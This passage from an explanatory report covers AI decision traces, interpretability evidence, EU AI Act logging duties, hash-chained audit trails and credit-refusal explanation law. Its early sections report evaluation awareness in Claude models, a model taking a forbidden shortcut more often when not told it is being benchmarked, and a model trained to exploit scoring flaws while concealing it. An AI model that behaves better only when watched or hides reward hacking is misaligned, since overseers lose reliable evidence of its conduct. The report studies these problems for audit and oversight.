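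Anthropic has also developed a way to turn activations into ordinary sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes it as a pair of modules, one that puts an activation into words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from those words. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found unstated suspicions there too. The descriptions are easy to read, but a model writes them, and a plausible description can be wrong.

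A stronger check is to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, then repeated its behavioural audits and tests of deception and flattery. If a model behaves worse with these representations suppressed, the original audits made it look safer than it is. Anthropic also repeated a test of biology knowledge, presumably to see whether the suppression had damaged the model's general abilities.

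For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic tried to link the model's suspicion that it was being tested to particular choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This omission is serious because the 43% could reflect many trivial changes or a few important ones.

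Another weakness is that the evaluators are often models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators came largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

An outside researcher estimated an effect on behaviour without access to the weights. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when one line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and tried only this one change to the prompt because such measurements are expensive. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from a private suspicion. Even so, the re-runs gave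 a rough estimate of the size and direction of an effect that the internal analysis had left open.

Researchers have also used interpretability to find a motive that a model had learned to conceal. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. When asked for a poem, the model tended to add a rhyme about the task at the end. Suppressing the features for the flaws cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. A trace would have contained the rhymes but not the real reason for them. However, Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal beforehand, which made it much easier to find.

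### Limits of internal evidence

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model also imitates the original imperfectly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that account for the difference but have no interpretation. If an important part of the calculation is in an error node, the graph can look clear and still omit the cause.

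These methods are harder to use on long runs. An attribution graph explains one token, whereas an agent that makes 40 tool calls may produce many thousands of tokens. Someone has to choose which tokens to explain, which is hard if a decision, such as releasing a payment, built up over several steps. Boppana and colleagues note that older interpretability tools generally scale poorly to very long texts.

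Probes can cover a whole run, but they have trouble with long runs too. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models transcripts of failed runs and trained probes to find the faulty step. With Qwen 7B, the probe found it in 47.6% of short runs, which averaged nine steps, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. In runs that averaged 29 steps, the probe found it in 28.6%, the best result for any of the seven models.

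Those results favour internals only when the same small model reads the trace. Claude Opus 4.8, with no access to the small model's activations, found 39.3% of the faulty steps in the long runs when the researchers simply asked it to. The percentages suggest the test had only 28 long runs, so the comparison is rough. But a bank may well learn more from a strong model that reads the trace than from the activations of a weak one.

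Only the vendor of a rented model can use these methods on it. The vendor can publish the results, as Anthropic does, but outsiders have to trust its choice of cases and its description of the findings. A company that runs an open model can use the methods itself if it has the specialists.

Even perfect access would not show who authorised an action. If the bank's agent read a message claiming that a compliance officer had approved the €48,000 transfer, its activations might well contain a representation of an approved payment. They would look much the same whether the officer had sent the message or a fraudster had. To tell the difference, the bank needs the login record and the officer. The three kinds of evidence answer different questions:

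| Question | Trace | Re-runs | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Yes, if the record is complete | No | No |
| Did the rules permit it, and who approved it? | Yes, if the necessary fields are there and genuine | No | No |
| Did the evidence support the action? | A reviewer can judge this from the recorded evidence | No | No |
| Does a particular input affect the outcome? | No | Yes, as an average over many runs | Sometimes, if researchers also alter the activations and check the output |
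| How did the model get from the input to the answer? | Only in the model's own words | Only by testing one guess at a time | Sometimes, and in part |

An investigator who wants to examine the internals after an incident also needs a good trace. The activations depend on the weights and the text so far, so anyone with both can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. If the bank has kept only a summary of the conversation, or has lost the thinking text, nobody can reconstruct the activations behind the decision. A bank that runs its own model should therefore keep the full text and the weights, even if it doesn't plan to use interpretability.

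## The EU AI Act's logging duty and the design of audit trails

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require some companies to keep automatic logs of what their AI systems do. The requirement covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some of the resulting decisions. None of these rules expressly requires an account of a model's weights. They also specify little about what a log must contain, so a lot depends on how companies design their logs.

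The Act would probably not apply to the agent in the invented example of the €48,000 transfer. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but the furniture importer is a company. The annex also exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. A bank that builds a system for itself can be both.

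| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
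| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

*Article 12*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

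The article gives no such list for recruitment systems, and it doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or permission checks. A company could hardly monitor its system without recording some of these. But all three purposes concern supervision of the system over time, so a log that meets them may still lack a field that an auditor needs for one person's case. Nian and colleagues proved that a single missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an action followed a rule.

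Both retention duties, as set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer that never receives a rented model's thinking text therefore has no duty under Article 26 to keep it. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation of how a model works. It requires enough transparency for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (RGPD, *Article 13*). aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, suggests explainability techniques as one way to help meet this requirement. Article 13 leaves the type and degree of transparency open, so a provider could also rely on test results and clear instructions.

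Deployers also need records of human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams assume an organisational chart is enough, when they need evidence of who reviewed the output, what authority that person had, what should have made them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### A log as an explanation

*Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) lets a person ask a deployer to explain its decision if the decision relied on the output of an Annex III system, had legal or similarly significant effects on them and, in their view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right doesn't cover safety systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same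 right.

Suppose a recruitment system ranks 200 applicants and a manager rejects everyone below 20th place. The log shows that the system ranked one applicant 57th and that the manager never opened the application. The log is strong evidence of the system's role in that rejection, and it may be more reliable than the manager's account.

The main elements of the decision are harder to establish. The log contains the applicant's CV, the job criteria and a stated reason, "limited experience in logistics". Anyone can check whether the CV supports that reason. But the CV also gives the applicant's age, and the log can't show whether age affected the ranking.

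Whether a log is enough depends on what "main elements" means. If it means the grounds on which the employer relied, a good log contains them, although somebody still has to select the relevant parts and put them in plain words. If it means the factors that actually produced the ranking, the employer needs more than the log. The employer could re-run the ranking many times, changing only the age, which requires no access to the model's weights.

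BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, supports the broader reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says an explanation should cover the specific data used, how the system used it and how it reached the outcome, because people can't complain about discrimination or poor oversight unless the explanation helps them recognise it. BEUC draws partly on a court ruling about the GDPR, the EU data protection law that gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The law firm Steptoe reads Article 86 similarly in its *EU AI Act Decoded*, which describes the explanation as a foundation for people to exercise their rights.

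BEUC is a campaigning organisation and its reading isn't binding, but its argument is strong, because an explanation that conceals the real influence would leave the applicant with little to challenge. A court would still be unlikely to read Article 86 as requiring an account of the weights, because the duty falls on the deployer, and many deployers rent their models and have no access to the weights.

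### The postponed dates and the unfinished standard

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

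The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, which the amendment does not postpone. It has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the amendment does postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet.

Systems already in use may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the whole Act, apparently including Article 86. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies will probably argue about whether a new model version or a rewritten prompt is a significant change to a system built on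 a language model, and they will need a record of those changes to settle the argument.

ISO/IEC 24970, a draft technical standard, could fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. It describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an information model for organising the recorded information. It is meant for use with a risk management system. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a record kept by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft.

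The European standards bodies are also drafting EN 18229-1, which refers to the ISO document and is intended to support compliance with the Act. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and which events deployers need for monitoring. In June the draft was still at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. For now, a company has to choose its own log fields and may have to change them later.

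### The history of a mortgage assistant

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that contains much more than Article 12 specifies. One of their examples is BankGPT, a fictional assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages, estimates what they can afford and passes them to staff. Human loan officers make the lending decisions. The bank further trains (fine-tunes) a supplier's language model on its own mortgage policies and old customer-service conversations.

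Suppose a customer follows mortgage advice from a bank's AI assistant, but the bank's underwriters then say the recommended mortgage is unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which model version was running, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

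In the proposed design, software adds an entry to the trail whenever somebody trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures the model. People add three other kinds of entry. An approval authorises a step, a waiver allows an exception to the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation states that something is true, for instance that the bank has a licence for its data. Each of these three records the person responsible, the reason, any conditions and the supporting documents. All entries use the same identifiers, so an investigator can retrieve everything about one deployment in chronological order.

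For BankGPT, the result might look like this. The details are invented.

| Date | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Training finished | Version 1.2, with the versions of the training data and code |
| 9 March | Approval | The model risk committee allows version 1.2 to answer general questions from 5% of customers |
| 12 March | Deployment | Version 1.2, prompt template 7, temperature 0.3, 5% of customers |
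| 1 April | Waiver | The head of digital channels allows template 8 without a suitability test until 30 April |
| 2 April | Settings changed | Template 8, which tells the assistant to recommend a product |
| 20 May | Conversation | Version 1.2, template 8, hashes of the question and answer |

If the complaint concerns the conversation on 20 May, the investigator can see that the waiver had expired 20 days earlier and that nobody had renewed it or restored template 7. The committee had also approved the assistant only for general questions. The bank broke its own rules even if the advice was good, and it knows whom to ask about the breach.

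The trail doesn't show that template 8 caused the bad advice, because the assistant might have recommended the same mortgage with template 7. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". But the bank could use the trail to design an experiment, re-running the conversation many times with each template and comparing the recommendations.

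Code could also have detected the problem before the customer noticed it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk systems might require a valid approval before any deployment. A similar rule could have restored template 7 when the waiver expired.

A small, publicly released Python library implements part of the design and shows that developers can add this kind of recording to common tools with little new code. How auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change anyone's behaviour remain questions for future research, so the case for it rests on the argument and the examples.

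### A hash chain with three entries

An investigator also needs to know that nobody changed the log after the complaint. Ojewale and colleagues' library makes later edits detectable with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the contents of three entries and H is the function that calculates a hash, then

h₁ = H(e₁, "GENESIS")

h₂ = H(e₂, h₁)

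h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

Suppose BankGPT's log contained only three entries. In the first entry, the fixed word "GENESIS" takes the place of a previous hash. The hashes in this example are invented and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real hash from this library.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval for general questions | GENESIS | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Version 1.2 deployed with template 7 | 3fa1 | 8c27 |
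| 3 | Template 8 replaces template 7 | 8c27 | d05e |

After the complaint, a manager changes entry 1 to say that the committee approved product recommendations. To verify the log, an auditor's software recalculates every hash. The altered entry 1 hashes to 71b9 instead of 3fa1, so the software reports a mismatch. If the manager also replaces the stored hash with 71b9, the software reports a mismatch at entry 2 instead, because entry 2 still lists 3fa1 as the previous hash.

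But the manager, or anyone else who can write to the file, can also recalculate all three hashes in a fraction of a second, and the forged chain will then pass the test. Its final hash will be different, say 46c8 instead of d05e, but an auditor can detect this only if somebody outside the manager's control kept a copy of d05e. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest registering hashes with an external timestamping service. A bank that did this every evening could still rewrite the current day's entries undetected, but not earlier ones.

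They also suggest that each organisation sign its entries with a secret key. This prevents an outsider from forging the bank's entries, but it doesn't stop somebody at the bank who has access to the key.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the manager deletes entry 3, the first two entries still match, and the assistant appears to have been using template 7 all along. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail, but replaying detects deletions only from the beginning or the middle, where they break a link. To detect a deletion from the end, the auditor again needs an outside copy of the latest hash.

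| What went wrong | Does the chain reveal it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited an entry or deleted one from the middle | Yes, unless they recalculated the later hashes | An outside copy of a later hash |
| Somebody deleted the latest entries | No | An outside copy of the latest hash |
| Somebody rewrote the whole chain | No | An outside copy of any hash after the first change |
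| The software never recorded an event | No | A separate record, such as one from the tool that carried out the action |
| Somebody made a false entry at the time | No | The people and documents that the entry names |

The last two problems may well be the most common, since neither requires anyone to tamper with the log. A developer can forget to log blocked requests, or a manager can record an approval for a meeting that never took place. The chain then preserves the incomplete or false record unchanged. Khatchadourian's experiment with deleted tool calls showed that such a record can look normal.

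### Who holds the evidence

In the BankGPT case, the bank controls the log that an investigator would use against it. Ojewale and colleagues recognise that audit trails shift some accountability work from outside watchdogs to the companies themselves, and that this raises the question of who controls access. They propose that the trail also record each time somebody exports part of it, so that a reviewer can see who looked at which evidence.

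Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation but doesn't mention the log, so it may not let a rejected applicant compare the explanation with the log. Some public bodies, such as those that enforce equality law, have stronger powers. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the authority supervising the AI system for records kept under the Act, and that authority must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This may be a more practical way to uncover discrimination, especially since a pattern may appear only across many people's records.

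The supplier of the original model holds another part of the evidence. If the supplier updated the model on 15 May without changing the name the bank uses to call it, the bank's trail would show the same model before and after that date. Only the supplier's records would show the update. The supplier may refuse to share those records because they contain trade secrets or other customers' data.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier instead publish a signed pointer, which is a reference to one entry in its own log with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash of the model file. The bank stores the pointer in its trail. If there is a dispute later, an auditor with access to the supplier's log can check that the entry matches the pointer. Alternatively, a neutral organisation could keep a shared log for both companies.

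A pointer helps the auditor find the right record and makes it hard for the supplier to substitute another one undetected. It doesn't prove that the record is accurate or complete, and an auditor who has no right to open the supplier's log learns very little from it. The bank should therefore agree on access, version numbers and retention periods in its contract with the supplier, well before a complaint arises.

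### Personal data in the log

The full text of a mortgage conversation may contain a customer's income, debts and family circumstances. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal information as possible and preferring metadata, such as times and version numbers, to raw text. Their library stores hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview. A bank would have to add encryption and access controls for the log, because the library provides neither.

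This protects privacy but makes investigation much harder. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of the conversation is genuine, but nobody can recover the conversation from it. If the bank has deleted the text, it will know which template was in use but not what the assistant said, and nobody can re-run the case or recompute the model's activations.

Deleting text from a chained entry would look like tampering, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the conversation in a separate, restricted store and put only its hash in the chain. The bank can then delete the text when the law requires it without breaking the chain. If the text is short or predictable, such as an income, an outsider can guess it, calculate the hash and see whether it matches. Adding a long random string to the text before calculating the hash prevents this, as long as the bank stores the string with the text and deletes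 both together.

The Act sets a minimum retention period of six months but allows data protection law to override it. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the minimum as a legal baseline for companies' retention schedules. Six months may be far too short for a mortgage, because a customer can discover a problem a year after the conversation. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a bank that deletes everything after six months could still be in breach. The bank could reasonably keep the version history and approvals for many years, since they contain little customer data. It could keep conversations for a shorter period and extend that period automatically when somebody complains.

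These records also cover employees. A log of how quickly each loan officer approves the assistant's suggestions is good evidence of whether human oversight works, and Caputo recommends looking for that pattern. A manager could use the same figures to push slower officers to approve files faster, which would weaken the oversight the log was meant to document. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers, and they want access limited to people with a legitimate reason.

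## Credit refusals and the duty to give the reasons actually used

Lenders in the United States and the European Union often have to tell applicants why they were refused credit, and the reasons given must be the ones that actually decided the case. This requirement is stricter than the AI Act's logging duty. A decision trace can meet it if fixed code made the decision and recorded the reason. If a language model made the decision, the trace contains only the model's statement of its reasons, which may be false.

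### The adverse-action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or income from public assistance. It also requires them to give reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or closing an account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. For consumer credit, the notice must normally be in writing and either state specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

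The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

Lenders may choose from a checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, but ticking the closest one isn't enough if it wasn't the factor they used. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

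Regulation B requires a lender to name the factors that actually counted against the applicant, but not to explain how or why they did. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It could therefore comply without anyone explaining a model's weights, as long as it had some other way to find out which factors mattered.

The commentary was written for credit scores and loan officers' judgements, and a language model doesn't fit either category very well. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". The rule requires the principal reasons whatever the method. A lender could argue that its language model reads a file much as a loan officer does, and cite a trace as proof of what the model reviewed, but that would not establish the principal reasons, because a model can read a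 fact that has no effect on its decision.

### Withdrawn circulars and a surviving rule

The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand their own system is no defence. Some methods explain a model's decision afterwards by approximating the model. According to a footnote, lenders that use these methods must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which the bureau thought might be impossible for some opaque models.

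CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses vague reasons for refusing or reducing credit. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, a notice that gives the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender used the profession to predict future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

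The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The bureau gave no separate reason for these two in the official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which covered 67 documents. It said that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was never binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

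The duty to give accurate reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars had mostly applied to algorithms. The bureau amended Regulation B in April and May 2026, but its summary of the changes, CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions none to applicants' notices and still lists adverse-action notices among the subjects the regulation covers. The May amendment removed "denial-reason data" from the information that lenders report about small-business loans, which is separate from the notices they give applicants.

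The April amendment may make accurate notices more important. It removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Showing that an agent refuses one group more often would not establish liability on its own, so evidence about why the lender refused a particular person matters more. Two organisations sued the bureau over this and other changes in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

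The advocacy group Better Markets also says that the AI framework of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

Colorado's new duty is easier to meet with a trace. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A customer could use the data to spot a debt that belongs to somebody else, but a list of 300 transactions wouldn't tell them which ones led to the refusal.

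### A refused phone contract in Austria

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted those words in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the profiling behind the refusal.

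An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

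The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used, and the company could not withhold it because the system was complex. If the actual profiling differed from the result the company had sent her, the company had to explain the difference.

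The Court also said that sending her the formula or a detailed description of every step in the decision wouldn't be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. By that reasoning, a bank couldn't meet its duty by sending a rejected applicant the complete trace of an agent's run. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A bank that used a language model would usually have to re-run the case with changed data to work that out.

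The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. The ruling doesn't state that she must. It confirms her right to check that her personal data are correct, but she could find it very hard to detect a false account of how a company used correct data.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A lender therefore can't decide alone to withhold its scoring method as a trade secret, and an independent body can compare the explanation with the evidence.

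Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that a credit agency's score counts as such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role, as the Court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA*. Since 20 November 2026, the new Consumer Credit Directive has let consumers request an explanation and a human review of a creditworthiness assessment even if automated processing of their data was merely "involved". A lender probably can't avoid that duty by having an employee approve each refusal. The AI Act's right to an explanation may eventually apply to such decisions too.

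### One refusal by a rule and by a language model

Suppose an American applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,800 a month towards existing debts and asks for a loan of $15,000. One lender automatically refuses anybody whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. Its software calculates

debt ratio = 1,800 / 4,000 = 45%

and refuses the loan. The trace contains both amounts, the limit, the version of the rule and the result. The lender can tick "excessive obligations in relation to income" on the sample form, and this is the true reason because the code used nothing else.

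Anyone can also work out that debt payments of $1,600 or an income of $4,500 would have put the applicant within the limit and changed the result. The trace could still contain a mistake, such as a loan she has already repaid, but she can dispute the mistake once she knows the reason for the refusal. Nobody needs to examine a model's internals, because no model took part in the decision.

A lender gives a language model a woman's loan application, a year of her bank statements and a paragraph explaining why she wants the money. The model recommends a refusal and writes "insufficient income", and the lender copies those words into its notice. The decision trace doesn't show whether her income led to the recommendation.

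The lender could test this by raising her income to $6,000 in the application and the statements, adjusting the account balances to match, and re-running the case many times. It could also keep her income as it was and change something else. The table gives two invented sets of results, one in which her income hardly matters and one in which it matters a lot.

| Change to the file | Refusals in 100 runs, if income hardly matters | Refusals in 100 runs, if income matters |
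|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 |
| Income raised to $6,000 | 90 | 20 |
| Payments to a pawnshop removed | 24 | 89 |
| Applicant's name changed | 91 | 27 |

If the lender gets the results in the middle column, "insufficient income" looks false, because raising her income by 50% made almost no difference, while removing the pawnshop payments prevented most of the refusals. The lender should still test higher incomes, in case $6,000 is also too little for a loan of this size. If those make no difference either, it should not send a notice that gives her income as the reason. She might spend a year looking for a better-paid job and then be refused again because of the same payments.

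In the right-hand column, the stated reason passes the test because a higher income prevents most refusals. But changing her name has almost as large an effect. If the new name suggests a different national origin, the model may be applying a higher income threshold to some groups than to others, which would be unlawful. The notice would then name a real factor but omit the one that most needed investigating, and a lender that tested only the stated reason would not discover the omission.

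The income test is also too easy to pass. More income makes almost any borrower safer, so a large enough rise might outweigh the pawnshop payments even if they had caused the refusal. The lender would see fewer refusals and wrongly conclude that low income was the reason. It would learn more by also comparing her with applicants whom the model narrowly approved. If most of them earned about $4,000 too, her income probably didn't set her apart.

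Even a careful lender can test only the factors it thinks of, and a year of bank statements may contain hundreds of details that influence the model, alone or in combination. Access to the model's weights might suggest other factors to test, but the lender couldn't use it to certify an individual notice. The lender would also have to finish its tests within the 30 days Regulation B allows, so it would need to run them routinely rather than wait for a complaint.

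### A scorecard as the deciding step

The lender could avoid much of this work by letting a simpler model make the decision. Rudin (2019) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin points out that an explanation produced by a second, simpler model must sometimes be wrong, because if the second model always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, so a reader can't fully trust any one explanation.

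Rudin proposes using models that people can follow, such as short lists of rules or scorecards that add up points. Rudin argues that these models are no less accurate than others when the data already consist of meaningful categories, such as a person's age or number of debts, though many engineers assume otherwise. In one example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 factors.

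A scorecard also makes it much easier to write an accurate notice. Suppose a lender requires 60 points, and the applicant gets 47:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who narrowly passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Payment history | 22 | 20 | +2 |
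| Total | 47 | 63 | −16 |

The official commentary allows lenders to use this comparison to choose the reasons. The lender lists the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, here her debts and the number of recent enquiries. These reasons come from the same points that produced the refusal. The commentary also allows lenders to compare her with all applicants, which could produce a slightly different list. So even with a fully transparent model, the lender has some choice over which reasons to call the principal ones.

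A language model could still read the applicant's bank statements and extract her monthly debt payments for the scorecard. VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials, divides the work similarly. The applicant can check the extracted amount against her own records. But she would have no such check if the lender asked the model to rate her "financial responsibility" from 1 to 10 and entered the rating in the scorecard. The lender could truthfully report that the rating led to the refusal, but nobody would know why the model gave her that rating.

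The accuracy argument is weaker for raw bank transactions and free text, because a scorecard can use only the information that someone has turned into a factor. Some applicants with little credit history might benefit from a model that can use other signs of reliability. A lender would need to compare both methods on its own past loans to measure how much accuracy it would lose with a scorecard, then decide whether avoiding that loss justified the risk of giving false reasons.

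Experiments with people also suggest that simple models aren't always easier to supervise. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested models for two public policy problems and found that people may understand opaque models about as well as simple ones. These findings are good reasons to test how well staff can oversee a scorecard, but the scorecard keeps its main advantage under Regulation B, because the lender can still read the factors directly from the calculation.

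Recent work on European law supports Rudin's doubts about explaining opaque models afterwards. SmarterArticles describes several papers from 2026. In one, three researchers in Germany show that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. Scorecards share some of this weakness. An applicant can learn that her debts put her 12 points behind the people who narrowly passed, but somebody would have to compare the card's scores with how past borrowers repaid their loans to judge whether it gives debts too much weight.

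## Clinical advice and the duty to show its basis

A lender has to find out what caused a refusal before it can write an accurate notice. Under American law, by contrast, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can check the basis for its recommendations. A decision trace can meet this condition even when a language model gives the advice, because a doctor can read a lab result or a guideline without knowing what happened inside the model. In experiments, though, doctors who had the chance to check wrong advice often accepted it.

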